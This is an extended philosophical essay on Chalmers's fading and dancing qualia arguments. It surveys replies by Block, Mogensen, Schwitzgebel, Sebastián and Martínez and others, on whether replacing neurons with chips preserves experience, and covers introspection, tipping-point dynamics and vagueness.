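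Chalmers accepts that patients who deny their blindness probably have no visual experience, but says that they are no longer fully rational. When illness has damaged the way someone forms beliefs, they may believe almost anything, such as that they are Napoleon. Joe's beliefs fit together, and he doesn't make up excuses because he has no mistakes to explain. He doesn't walk into furniture and would pass any eye test.

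Mogensen thinks that if surgeons replaced the visual areas first, Joe might lose all visual experience without knowing it. A stroke can leave someone blind and unaware of it, a condition called Anton syndrome, so Mogensen thinks Chalmers still needs to explain why it is so much harder to believe that silicon could do the same. The obvious answer is that a stroke destroys abilities that the chips preserve. In Anton syndrome, we can see what has gone wrong, both in the brain and in what the patient can do, but we would find no such fault in Joe.

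Block draws on a similar disorder, in which patients who are paralysed on one side of the body deny that they are paralysed. Phillips reports that Block sees these patients as a corrective to an idea he attributes to Chalmers and Michael Tye, that people's beliefs about their experience can't differ greatly from the experience itself. The patients do show that a conscious person can be very wrong about their own condition. But they too have brain damage and have lost some function, so they don't show whether someone could be equally wrong with every function intact.

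### Is there anything wrong with Joe?

Block also denies that Joe is healthy. According to Mogensen's summary of part of *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block argues that Joe has a pathology, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring completely. Block also argues that Chalmers begs the question. Chalmers says Joe's processes work as well as the original person's because the two are functional duplicates. This assumes that whether a mind is working properly depends only on its functional organization, and someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue has no reason to agree.

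Suppose a mechanic secretly converts a petrol car to run on a battery, and installs a box that sends the fuel gauge whatever signal the tank would have sent. The needle moves as before and the car drives normally, but there is no petrol. We would find no fault if we examined only the gauge and its wiring, but the gauge has failed if its purpose is to show how much petrol the car has. Similarly, Joe's introspection works perfectly if we judge it by its effects on the rest of his brain, but not if its purpose is to show him what he is experiencing.

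Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and rely on the observation that sensible people with undamaged brains are generally right about their experience. But all those people have living brains, and a life-based theorist can say they are generally right because their experience and their beliefs about it both depend on the same living tissue. Chips separate the experience from the beliefs, so we shouldn't expect the same of Joe. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. He also finds Joe's case so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

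One possible repair to the argument compares Joe with the person before replacement began. The two have the same organization, so both would call their experience bright, however faint Joe's became. The original person's belief is true, but a faint experience in a suitably altered brain would have led to the same belief. This may seem to threaten everyone's knowledge of their own experience. The life-based theorist can answer that such beliefs are still reliable in unaltered brains, just as a petrol gauge is reliable in cars that no mechanic has altered. The repair therefore makes fading less attractive without showing that it is impossible.

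Much of this dispute depends on what each side finds plausible. Tye agrees with Chalmers that someone whose neurons were replaced one by one with equivalent chips would still be conscious. Phillips reports that Block, replying to Tye's defence of this view, counted ten appeals to "plausibility" or a related word.

### Why believe Joe if we don't believe the robot?

David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raised a different problem in a 2021 paper on tests for machine consciousness, and Schwitzgebel later applied it to Chalmers's argument. That argument is meant for people who doubt that a silicon brain could have experiences and don't believe Robot when it says, "Of course I'm conscious." Joe forms his opinion about his own experience in much the same way as Robot, so these people need a reason to trust it.

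The answer might depend on what introspection is. Some philosophers hold that a process counts as introspection only if it gets the experience right. A sceptic about silicon who accepts this will say that Robot doesn't introspect and its words come from some other process. But a brain that is 90% silicon is very like Robot's, so perhaps its owner doesn't introspect either. Other philosophers hold that introspection can go wrong. A sceptic who agrees with them can say that Robot introspects but gets the wrong answer, so Joe might too.

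Schwitzgebel illustrates the problem with a simple model of the brain. Suppose one region produces the feeling of thirst, and a separate introspection module detects thirst by querying that region. Surgeons then replace the region with chips that copy everything it did, so the module's query gets the same reply as before. After careful reflection, the person concludes that they are still thirsty. If silicon can't support the feeling of thirst, the chips' accuracy has led the person to a false conclusion.

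Chalmers can reply in part with his remark that nobody is there to be wrong in Robot's case. His premise is about conscious beings, and Joe does have experiences, so Chalmers can treat Joe and Robot differently without simply taking Joe's word for anything. But having some experience doesn't show that Joe's beliefs about it are still accurate. In Schwitzgebel's model, the person might have vivid experiences of sight and sound and still be wrong about thirst.

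How much this weakens the argument depends on why someone doubts that silicon can be conscious. Someone who has no theory, but finds a conscious silicon brain hard to imagine, may find Joe even harder to accept and change their mind. But someone with good evidence that experience needs metabolism should expect introspection to fail once chips replace the tissue it is supposed to report on. Joe's mistake follows from that person's theory, so it should not surprise them much.

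### Switching between neurons and chips

In Chalmers's second argument, which he calls "dancing qualia", the change happens in an instant, while the person is paying attention. The person's failure to notice it therefore can't be explained by the change being gradual, as it might be in the fading case.

Chalmers first looks at the series at the points where chips have replaced 10% of the brain, then 20%, and so on. If the first brain has vivid experience and the last has none, experience has to disappear over ten steps. If we could measure vividness on a scale from 100 down to 0, it would fall by an average of 10 points per step, so it would fall by at least 10 points in at least one step. He concludes that some pair of systems must differ in no more than a tenth of their make-up and yet have noticeably different experiences.

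Suppose that surgeons take the silicon circuit that makes the difference and install it as a backup in the head of the person with the more vivid experience. Both circuits receive the same signals, so they stay in matching states, but a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain. Until someone flips the switch, the backup does nothing, and Chalmers says that its presence makes no difference. After the flip, the person is physically almost the same as the neighbour with fainter experience. If a life-based theory is right, the red uniforms turn pale in the person's experience, then bright again when someone flips the switch back. Yet the person's organization stays the same throughout, so they don't startle, exclaim or even lose the thread of a conversation.

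Chalmers also argued that if such changes could go unnoticed, we would have reason to doubt our own experience. The molecules in our brains change constantly while our functional organization stays much the same, so if material mattered, our experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing. The only principled place he could find to draw a line was at the level of function, which doesn't separate this turnover from the replacement of neurons with functionally equivalent silicon. Life-based theorists can draw the line at metabolism, which includes the turnover of molecules but not the operation of a chip.

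Chalmers limits the switch to about a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, someone might say that flipping it created a new person, who would naturally notice no change. He thinks the limit could perhaps rise to 20% or 25%. He also admits that very slight differences could escape notice, such as a change from one dark red to a barely darker one. But if colour experience depends mainly on a small part of the visual cortex, a small circuit could alter it completely.

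Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, maintain that the argument fails even with this limit. They imagine Bob looking at an apple that appears red when he uses his living visual cortex and blue when he uses a silicon one. They call the whole system CarboBob when it includes the living cortex and SiliBob when it includes the silicon one. When the switch flips, the experience of the system connected to Bob's body changes from red to blue, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences a change. In their view, Chalmers infers an experience of change from a change of experience without justifying the step.

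Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that the step is false. To notice that the apple had changed colour, SiliBob would have to compare how it looks now with a memory of how it looked before. But a brain remembers a sight by partly reactivating the mechanisms it used for seeing, not by storing a sample of the colour. SiliBob's visual mechanisms are silicon, so he both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue. Even if each flip destroyed Bob's whole brain and replaced it with a new copy, the silicon copy would be physically the same whether or not a living brain had come before it. They infer that its experiences would be the same too, so they couldn't include a change from red.

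A defender of Chalmers might reply that noticing a change doesn't always require memory. Schwitzgebel lists, as one possibly essential feature of consciousness, that every experience seems to cover between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. If a flip happened within that time, a single experience might include both red and blue. But van Heuveln and colleagues can answer that SiliBob's experience just after the flip depends on his physical state at that moment, which is the same as if he had always been silicon.

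Their objection is less effective in Joe's case. Suppose the switch turns bright red into pale pink. After the flip, the person sees pink and remembers pink, which explains why they notice no change. But they still call what they now see bright red, and that is wrong whatever they remember. This is one reason to agree with Chalmers's later opinion that the fading argument is the stronger of the two.

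### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing whether experience survives neural replacement by asking the person who undergoes it. Surgeons would replace a small part of a volunteer's brain with a chip, in an area that matters for consciousness, and the volunteer would check whether any experience had gone missing. If the volunteer reported a loss, that kind of chip would have failed. If the surgeons went on replacing areas and the volunteer reported no loss, Schneider would take this as evidence that the chips can support consciousness.

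Udell and Schwitzgebel's 2021 paper was a criticism of this test. A chip that does everything the old tissue did will also preserve what the volunteer says. The volunteer is therefore certain to report "no change" if experience has survived, and equally certain to report it if experience has faded. Someone who starts out thinking that the two outcomes are equally likely should still think so after hearing the report:

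*P(experience survived, given "no change") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5*

Chalmers says there would be no point in doing his switching experiment on himself, because he already knows he would report a constant shade of red. He would also become even more convinced that experience depends on organization. He admits that this would not be a proof, but thinks it would be hard to dispute. But if every theory predicts the same result with certainty, the result gives no reason to prefer his theory.

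The volunteer's own beliefs about consciousness make no difference either. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) considers integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system. According to the paper, the argument that Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch base on this theory implies that experience would fade as digital parts replaced neurons. In the paper's scenario, tiny robots map each neuron's signals and connections, then pass signals to and from a software copy of it. The patient supports the theory and expects to lose her experience, but if the copies are exact, she will say afterward that everything looks as vivid as ever. According to her own theory, she would say this even if her experience had faded, so she can't treat her report as evidence against the theory without first assuming that her introspection still works.

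Block (2008), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, raises a general form of this problem by asking how scientists can separate the neural basis of experience from the mechanisms of access that underlie reports. In ordinary experiments, they can at least vary what people see and look for brain activity that doesn't depend on reporting it, but in the chip test they have only the person's report.

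A volunteer who complained of missing experience would give useful information to anyone considering such an implant. But the complaint would show that the chip wasn't an exact functional duplicate, since an exact duplicate would have left the volunteer's words unchanged. The chip might have failed because silicon can't support experience, or because it sent the wrong signals to the rest of the brain. If engineers corrected the signals, the volunteer would stop complaining, whether or not the missing experience had come back.

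## Could experience vanish all at once?

A life-based theorist who finds Joe implausible can say that nobody like him would ever exist. On this view, which denies claim 3, the person at the basketball game sees bright red uniforms until surgeons replace one more neuron, and then experiences nothing. The person's reports about the colours become false at that point, but no conscious being is making the mistake, so claim 4 can still be true. The brain version of the life requirement predicts this kind of sudden loss if experience needs a fixed share of living neurons. If the share is a third, a person could feel a headache at full strength with about 28.7 billion living neurons and feel nothing with one fewer.

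### Arbitrary cut-offs and jumps in the laws of nature

Chalmers thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to choose 50% living neurons over 25%. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) also supposes that experience vanishes when surgeons replace a single component, and then has them replace that component in ten or more smaller steps. Either experience fades over those steps, as it does for Joe, or it vanishes at one of them, and the surgeons can divide that step too. Eventually the theorist must accept either that experience fades or that changing something tiny, perhaps a few molecules, can eliminate a whole field of experience.

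His other objection is that in every fundamental law known so far, one magnitude depends continuously on another. If a planet moves slightly further from its star, for example, the pull of gravity weakens slightly. A law on which vivid experience gave way to none, with nothing in between, would contain a kind of jump that none of these laws has.

The charge of arbitrariness is the easier one to answer, because ordinary objects have breaking points. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Nir Aides imagines a delicate vase hanging from a rope while someone cuts the rope one fibre at a time. Eventually the remaining fibres cannot hold the weight, and the vase falls and smashes, even though the last fibre cut was no different from the others. If a theorist could similarly explain why experience needs a certain amount of living tissue, the neuron whose replacement ends experience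 would not have to be special.

The vase example doesn't resolve the objection about laws, because the vase passes through every height between the rope and the floor. Chalmers anticipated this sort of example. In nonlinear systems, a tiny change in one quantity can cause a huge change in another, but the second quantity still passes through intermediate values. If vividness behaved like the height of the vase, experience would still fade, even if very quickly.

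Aides also mentions the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold. An electron is either ejected or not, but just above the threshold, electrons leave with almost no energy, and their maximum energy rises smoothly with the frequency. If vividness followed this pattern, experience would be very faint near the threshold, so this example too is closer to fading than to the sudden loss of a throbbing headache.

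Aides has a better point when he asks why experience should obey a principle drawn from physics. Chalmers himself holds that physics alone would give us no reason to expect experience. Chalmers can reply that the laws connecting brains with experience probably resemble other natural laws, but none of the laws he is generalizing from concerns experience. Some theorists also think that a headache is a kind of living process. They need no further law to connect the two, so for them the question is whether that process can stop abruptly.

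### A model with a tipping point

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that Chalmers overlooks what continuous systems can do. They accept that such a system never jumps from one value to another. But it may spend nearly all its time at or near a few stable values, and a minute change in the conditions can make one of those values disappear. They illustrate this with an equation for the vividness of a person's experience:

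*dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵*

Here *H* is vividness, *dH/dt* is its rate of change, and *L* is a control parameter that corresponds to the number of active neurons. A life-based theorist would have to count only living neurons, since the chips are just as active. *L* also has to be a rescaled count, because it takes negative values.

Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. That is always so when *H* = 0. For the other cases, dividing by *H* leaves *L + H² − H⁴ = 0*, which has the solutions:

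*H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2*

The plus sign gives a stable level of vivid experience, and *H* returns to it after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives an unstable level when *L* is between −1/4 and 0. If *H* is slightly above that unstable level, it climbs to the vivid level, and if it is slightly below, it falls towards zero.

As an illustration, suppose that *L* falls evenly over the replacement series from 0.5, when all the neurons are alive, to −0.5, when none are.

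| Living neurons | L | Stable vivid level | Unstable level | Is H = 0 stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.17 | none | no |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | none | no |
| 40% | −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | yes |
| 30% | −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | yes |
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.71, on the point of disappearing | 0.71 | yes |
| 20% | −0.3 | none | none | yes |

When *L* = −1/4, the two non-zero levels meet at *H* = √(1/2), or about 0.71. When *L* is lower, the number under the square root is negative, so neither level exists. Vividness then falls towards zero, the only stable value left. No member of the series settles at a vividness between zero and 0.71.

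The equation also implies that surgeons could not undo the loss by putting the last neuron back. As the table shows, *H* = 0 remains stable until *L* has risen to 0. On the illustrative scale, they would have to restore a quarter of the brain, about 21.5 billion neurons, before a slight disturbance could grow into vivid experience again. Chalmers imagined making experience blink in and out by switching one neuron back and forth, which would not work in this model. But if two people each had 40% of their neurons left, one who was still losing neurons could have vivid experience while one who was regaining them after experience had vanished had none. There is no evidence that brains behave this way.

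The model doesn't get rid of fading either. On the illustrative scale, vividness drops by about 40%, from 1.17 to 0.71, before the tipping point, while the person goes on reporting no change. A different scale could reduce this drop, but if *H* is zero in dreamless sleep, the drop must still be at least 29%. People wake from such sleep, and *H* can recover from zero only when *L* is at least 0, which would give a healthy waking brain a vividness of at least 1. Someone at the tipping point is mistaken in the same way as Joe, though less badly.

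### Mogensen's replies

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys an equation of this kind. They say only that we should not assume that it doesn't. That may show that small causes can have large effects, which Chalmers accepts, but it does not make sudden loss more likely.

Neuroscientists have some evidence of tipping points in perception. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, modelled the macaque cortex during a stimulus-detection task. A bifurcation is a change in which stable states appear or disappear, as they do in the vividness equation. In a model like this one, however, the brain's activity changes, and with it what the animal can do. The replacement series keeps the pattern of activity the same throughout, so a tipping point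 in that pattern can't explain why experience stops.

Mogensen also points out that *H* still moves continuously from a positive value to zero, and that we cannot tell from the equation alone whether the fall is fast or slow. It can be very slow. If *L* is slightly below −1/4, by *ε*, vividness stays near 0.71 for roughly *π/√ε* units of time before it drops. On the illustrative scale, replacing one neuron lowers *L* by one part in 86 billion, so if the surgeons stopped just after the neuron that took *L* below −1/4, the delay would be at least 900,000 units. If a unit were a millisecond, that would be a quarter of an hour. Even after the drop, *H* approaches zero without reaching it.

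Sebastián and Martínez could reply that a short transition does little harm to their view. Someone whose experience dimmed over half a second would be in Joe's position only for that half-second, perhaps too briefly to form an opinion about it. This seems right, but they would have to show separately that the transition is that fast.

In the model, a given level of vividness can abruptly become stable or unstable. Mogensen answers that this is no exception to Chalmers's rule about magnitudes, because stability is arguably not a magnitude. He considers whether consciousness might depend on the stability of something, so that it ended as soon as that stability was lost. That thing can't be vividness, because a person with any level of vividness is having an experience, whether or not the level is stable. He doesn't see what else it could be, given that the brain's functional organization has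 to stay the same. He does defend sudden loss on other grounds, which concern hidden boundaries in what counts as a brain.

### The point where self-maintenance fails

Life-based theorists may have a better candidate in the point at which a living system stops maintaining itself. Maturana and Varela, in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), say that an autopoietic system cannot be established gradually. We can imagine a system that a small change would make autopoietic, but they think it would be "intermediate only in our description". They are discussing how autopoietic systems begin, but if they are right, such a system should not be able to stop being autopoietic gradually either.

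A cell might lose 100 membrane molecules a minute and make 105. If damage to its enzymes cuts production to 99, the membrane shrinks and starts to leak. The cell then loses more enzymes, which cuts production further. Repairing the original damage an hour later may not save it. The cut-off lies where production no longer keeps up with loss, so it isn't arbitrary. A theorist could hold that experience requires a living system to be in a self-sustaining state and ends when that state stops being stable. This would at least give Mogensen a variable whose stability might matter.

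It is harder to show how a system could cross such a threshold while its function stayed the same. In ordinary cases function changes too, as when a dying neuron fires differently or a dying animal collapses. In the replacement series, the chips must do everything the neighbouring neurons depend on, including anything that keeps them alive, because sick neurons would send the wrong signals. The remaining tissue is therefore as healthy as before. Only the cells the surgeons remove stop maintaining themselves, and on the milder cell version, a small part of experience is lost with each one. Over tens of billions of cells, these small losses add up to fading.

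The brain and organism versions need one threshold for the whole system. Chalmers's stipulation allows this, since he fixes only enough of the organization to determine behaviour. Pumps, chips and artificial glands might keep blood pressure, temperature and conversation normal after the body had stopped maintaining itself. With no collapse to explain where the threshold lies, the theorist has to place it where self-maintenance gives way to maintenance by something else.

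It is difficult to say which replacement would end experience. If an organism must produce all of its own working parts to be conscious, a single chip would end its experience, and so would a pacemaker, yet people with pacemakers plainly have experiences. If it must produce only most of them, Chalmers can ask why the limit is 50% and not 25%. A theorist might do better to pick out one cycle of production, such as the one by which brain tissue rebuilds itself, and argue that experience depends on that cycle remaining closed. Replacing an essential link could then end experience at a definite step. This would answer the charge of arbitrariness, but the theorist would need evidence about which cycle matters.

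A sudden end might also seem odd if experience had a gradual beginning. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), Godfrey-Smith describes a view, popular in the later twentieth century, that experience is cognition as it seems from the inside. On that view, experience arose gradually as sensing, action and learning evolved. A life-based theorist can accept a gradual origin and still believe that experience could be lost suddenly. The first living things had only the simplest kinds of sensing and control, so they would have gained little or no experience by becoming alive. Someone who stopped being alive partway through the replacement series would still have all the abilities of a human being, so they would have far more experience to lose.

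### Experience in separate frames

Chalmers imagines a future in which many people have had part of their brains replaced. If consciousness could vanish suddenly, people close to the threshold might lose and regain it all day without any change in what they said or did. He expects us to find this hard to take seriously.

Mogensen replies that everyone's experience may flicker. Some researchers have found evidence that conscious perception comes in discrete frames with gaps between them, like a film. If so, we should expect not to notice the gaps, because we aren't conscious during them. This makes flickering easier to believe in than Chalmers's switching case, in which the person is conscious throughout.

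People cannot rule out discrete frames by examining their own experience. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Andrew Lee develops a model in which experiences that seem to change perfectly smoothly, such as hearing a pitch rise, have a felt character that changes in discrete steps. Lee concludes that introspection leaves open whether such experiences are continuous or discrete.

This evidence weakens one of Chalmers's reasons for rejecting sudden loss, since experience could apparently stop and restart without anyone noticing. But a gap caused by a chip would differ from a gap between frames. Suppose surgeons switch a basketball fan from the critical neuron to its chip for ten seconds and then switch back, and the fan's experience stops and returns with the neuron. If a player scores during those ten seconds, the fan's brain records the shot as usual, so the fan will remember seeing it. A conscious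 and rational person would then be wrong about whether they had experienced something a few seconds earlier. Gaps between frames need not produce such false memories, because they are too short to contain a whole event.

The gaps between frames, if they exist, presumably also depend on cycles in the brain's activity. They would show that experience can come and go while the material stays the same, whereas sudden loss requires that changing the material end experience even though the activity stays the same. Frames could still differ in vividness, and each might be slightly dimmer than the one before as chips replaced more neurons. The person would then be in the same position as Joe.

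## Could it be indeterminate whether experience remains?

According to Claim 5, if experience disappears along the replacement series, it must either fade or vanish suddenly. On both options, every member of the series either definitely has experiences or definitely has none. If some members neither definitely had experiences nor definitely lacked them, a life-based theorist might avoid Joe's enormous mistake without making all experience depend on a single neuron. Mogensen defends a reply of this kind, on which the middle of the series is much like the borderline between heaps of sand and smaller collections of grains.

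### The heap paradox

A million grains of sand can form a heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then 999,999 grains form a heap, and so do 999,998. After enough steps, a single grain counts as a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap. Each step looks harmless, but "heap" is a vague word with borderline cases, where it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

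The replacement argument also proceeds by tiny steps, so some readers suspect that it has the same flaw. In a heap-style version, the person at the start is conscious, replacing one neuron never makes a conscious person unconscious, and Robot is therefore conscious. Chalmers denies that he argues this way. He says heap arguments work by ignoring a continuum of cases, whereas he accepts that there could be one and gives separate reasons for thinking that nobody could be in the middle of it. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers does not need the premise about single neurons, since Chalmers seems to allow that one replacement could remove the last trace of a very faint experience.

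However, Chalmers's continuum runs from bright experience to faint experience. Everyone on it has some experience until the very end, just as a shrinking heap is still a heap for a while. The heap paradox depends on a different continuum, from things that are heaps to things that are not. Chalmers's objection to the case of Joe is that a conscious person could not be so wrong about his own experience. This leaves open whether someone could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

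### Between fading and sudden loss

Mogensen describes three stages. At first, the person definitely has the original vivid experience of the basketball game. Later it becomes indeterminate whether he has that experience, but he definitely has no other, so he never sees pale pink uniforms or hears a distant rumble. Near the end, he definitely lacks the original experience and still has no other, so he definitely experiences nothing.

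Mogensen's explanation of this middle stage starts from the theory that an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is H₂O. He draws on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who found that conscious experience involves coordinated activity linking groups of neurons across the brain. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why an artificial system with the right architecture could not be conscious.) Because the chips preserve the overall pattern, it never becomes the pattern that would be an experience of pale pink. But the material in which the pattern occurs changes, and it becomes less and less clear that this material is a brain.

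Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of any other philosopher there.

He uses neurons only as an illustration. He points out that "biological" is as vague as "brain", so any theory on which experience needs a biological basis can use the same reply. The reply best suits the brain version of the life requirement, because that version requires enough of the brain to be alive, and "enough" has no precise limit. On the milder cell version, each replacement still removes a little of what the person feels, so the problem of fading qualia returns. On the organism version, the doubtful cases arise when artificial organs replace the rest of the body. Enactive theorists who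 regard autopoiesis (self-production) as all-or-nothing would gain least from the reply, since their view may allow no borderline cases.

The reply also depends on how experience is related to the brain. If a headache is a pattern of activity in living tissue, any doubt about whether the tissue counts as living is also a doubt about whether there is a headache. But a dualist who accepts Saad's biological requirement thinks the headache is something further, which laws of nature connect with the tissue. It would be strange if the vagueness of "alive" left open whether this further thing existed. Such a dualist would probably need a precise law, and would then face Chalmers's objections to sudden loss again.

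### When half the brain is alive

Theories of vagueness differ on what it means for a statement to be indeterminate. According to one theory, supervaluationism, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither.

Suppose that experience requires a living brain, and that the acceptable precise meanings of "living brain" differ only in how much of the tissue must be alive. The strictest requires 60%, the most lenient requires 40%, and the others are evenly spread between them. If *p* is the percentage of living tissue, then between those limits the share of meanings on which experience remains is:

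*share = (p − 40) / 20*

| Living tissue | Share of meanings on which experience remains | "Experience remains" |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | all | true |
| 55% | three-quarters | indeterminate |
| 50% | half | indeterminate |
| 45% | one-quarter | indeterminate |
| 35% | none | false |

Some philosophers also hold that a statement can be more or less true. They can treat the share of meanings on which a statement is true as its degree of truth, so that at 50% it is half true that the person has a throbbing headache. This is different from his having a headache that throbs half as much, because he has the full headache on half of the meanings and feels nothing on the other half. There is no meaning on which he mistakes a mild twinge for a throbbing pain. Mogensen therefore avoids the conflict with claim 4, because no one who can truthfully be described as conscious is wrong about what his experience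 is like.

The person in the middle may still insist that he is definitely conscious, which is not true. Mogensen sees no great problem here, since Robot is further from the truth when it says the same thing, and Chalmers does not object to that case. Chalmers also presents his premise about introspection as a generalization from observation, but nobody has observed an uncontroversial borderline case of consciousness.

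In a brain of 86 billion neurons, going from 60% to 40% living neurons takes 17.2 billion replacements. Each precise meaning of "living brain" sets a cut-off somewhere in that range, so on each meaning one replacement ends experience. "Some step ends experience" is therefore true on all the meanings, which makes it true. But the meanings disagree about which step it is. The statement that experience ends when the number of living neurons drops from 43 billion to one fewer is true on only about one meaning in 17.2 billion, so it is not true, and the same goes for every other step. Similarly, before a raffle it may be settled that some ticket will win, but not which one. The draw eventually settles that, but nothing will ever settle which step ends experience.

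Whether Mogensen has refuted claim 5 depends on what "suddenly" means. If sudden loss requires a particular step that can truly be said to end experience, then experience disappears neither suddenly nor by fading, and claim 5 is false. If it requires only that some step or other ends experience, then the loss is sudden, and the theorist has denied claim 3 instead. Mogensen acknowledges that supervaluationists must accept that some step or other ends experience, and he offers a second defence that may reassure readers who find this worrying.

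### Handwriting that grows fainter

The second defence is mainly for epistemicists, who believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, implies that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap. If epistemicism is true and experience requires a living brain, then replacing one particular neuron takes the person from vivid experience to none.

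Mogensen thinks epistemicists can accept that replacing one neuron could end a vivid experience, since they already have to believe that it can turn a brain into something that is not a brain. To show how this could happen, he imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter down the page until there is no sentence left, but as long as there is a sentence to read, it describes the socks as bright yellow.

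In a penciled sentence about Teru's socks, the marks are what philosophers call the vehicle, and what the sentence says is its content. Experiences have content too. An experience of a yellow jersey represents the jersey as yellow, though the experience itself isn't yellow. Mogensen suggests that replacing neurons with chips might degrade an experience's vehicle without changing its content. The person would still experience red uniforms as bright red until the vehicle was too degraded to represent anything.

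Mogensen explains why the person might not notice the vehicle degrading by appealing to an assumption about introspection called weak transparency. When we try to examine our experience of a blue sky, we usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. G. E. Moore made a similar observation in 1903. Some philosophers hold that we can never attend to any other feature of an experience, but Mogensen assumes only that doing so is rare or difficult. If he is right, someone partway along the series can correctly report what his experience represents, and it would be unsurprising if he missed a change in the vehicle. Joe's mistake was baffling because he was wrong about the colours and sounds themselves.

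The assumption is more convincing for colours than for headaches. Most people can easily attend to how much a headache hurts, and its painfulness seems to belong to the experience, not to anything the experience represents. If chips reduced the pain, it would be odd for the person not to notice. Some philosophers reply that a severe pain represents part of the body as badly damaged, so its intensity is part of its content. Mogensen's defence covers everything the basketball fan feels only if something like this is true.

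The defence also has an advantage for anyone who doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases. An epistemicist can say that "living brain" is a vague expression with a hidden sharp boundary and that experience ends exactly there, so "conscious" need not be vague.

### Replacing the visual areas first

Suppose that, instead of replacing neurons at random, surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, and no others. If experience is a pattern of activity in living tissue, we might expect the person to lose his visual experience and keep the rest. This would raise Joe's problem in a new form, because he would be definitely conscious and rational, yet insist that the uniforms were bright red while having no visual experience of them.

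Mogensen therefore has to deny that visual experience alone would disappear, which he does by assuming what he calls neural holism. On this view, the activity that encodes sounds or pains produces experience only as part of an overall pattern of brain activity that brings the different kinds of information together. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, the person has the entire original experience, including its visual part. If it does not count, he has no experience at all. If it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any of the original experience.

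Suppose that visual neurons make up a fifth of the tissue involved in the pattern, and that the limits are still 40% and 60%. After surgeons replace them, 80% of the tissue is alive, so on this view the person definitely sees the bright red uniforms, even though no living neuron encodes the colour. If visual neurons instead made up half of the tissue, replacing them would make it indeterminate whether he still had a headache, even though the surgeons had not touched any neuron that encoded pain.

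Mogensen explains why holism does not lead to the absurd conclusion that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex either see normally or have no experience at all. In such a person, the surviving areas take part in a pattern that lacks visual information. That pattern still occurs in a living brain, and it constitutes an experience without sight. In the replacement case, the chips continue to supply visual information, so the overall pattern is the one that includes sight.

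Neural holism draws support from a more general view that a person's total experience at a moment is more basic than its parts, which are conscious only because they belong to it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, describe someone who tastes a madeleine while remembering the village of Combray. Tim Bayne and Chalmers have suggested that such experiences are unified because they are parts of a single, more complex experience. Barry Dainton starts instead from the individual experiences and a relation that joins them. Mogensen needs only a modest form of holism. He allows that the same pain can continue while the rest of a person's experience changes, much as a sound wave can pass from air into water, provided the pain is always part of some larger experience.

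Chalmers accepts a form of holism, so he cannot easily reject this step. Godfrey-Smith's idea that experience depends on large-scale rhythms in the brain also fits it fairly well. But other biological theorists cannot use it. Block, for example, thinks, much as Lamme does, that local activity is enough for visual experience. If that is right, each kind of experience can exist without the others, and replacing the visual areas would remove sight and leave the headache.

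Mogensen replies that theories like Lamme's also weaken the argument against Joe, but they allow for experiences that people cannot report, not for reports of experiences that people do not have. He also acknowledges that one can reject holism without adopting a local theory. Geoffrey Lee, for example, has argued against holism on other grounds, though Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objection. In a 2024 draft of his paper, Mogensen called the reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his reply. That seems right, because without holism a life-based theorist needs another explanation of how someone could lose all visual experience without realizing it.

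### Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Many philosophers think that it can never be indeterminate whether someone is conscious. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. The blog post *The Negative Semantic Argument* applies the same idea to a patient going under anaesthetic. The patient may be just barely conscious, but being in that state still definitely feels like something.

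Michael Antony turned this intuition into an argument. He holds that anyone who understands a vague word can imagine a series of cases running from things it clearly does not apply to, through borderline cases, to things it clearly applies to. For "bald", we can imagine men with less and less hair. Antony thinks that no property could play the role for "conscious" that the amount of hair plays for "bald". Having a point of view could not, because it already implies consciousness. Having a certain physical structure could not either, because our present concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism and dualism.

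Simon thinks Antony misstates the requirement, and proposes another. He argues that every borderline case has a description that would show a competent speaker what makes it borderline. In some settings, "earns about $200,000 a year" does this for "rich". But no physical description could do it for "conscious", because we can conceive of a zombie that fits the description and definitely has no experience. Descriptions of someone falling asleep or hearing a very quiet sound do not help either, because they leave open whether there is a sharp point at which experience begins or ends. Simon concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. His argument assumes only that zombies are conceivable, so objecting that they are impossible does not answer it.

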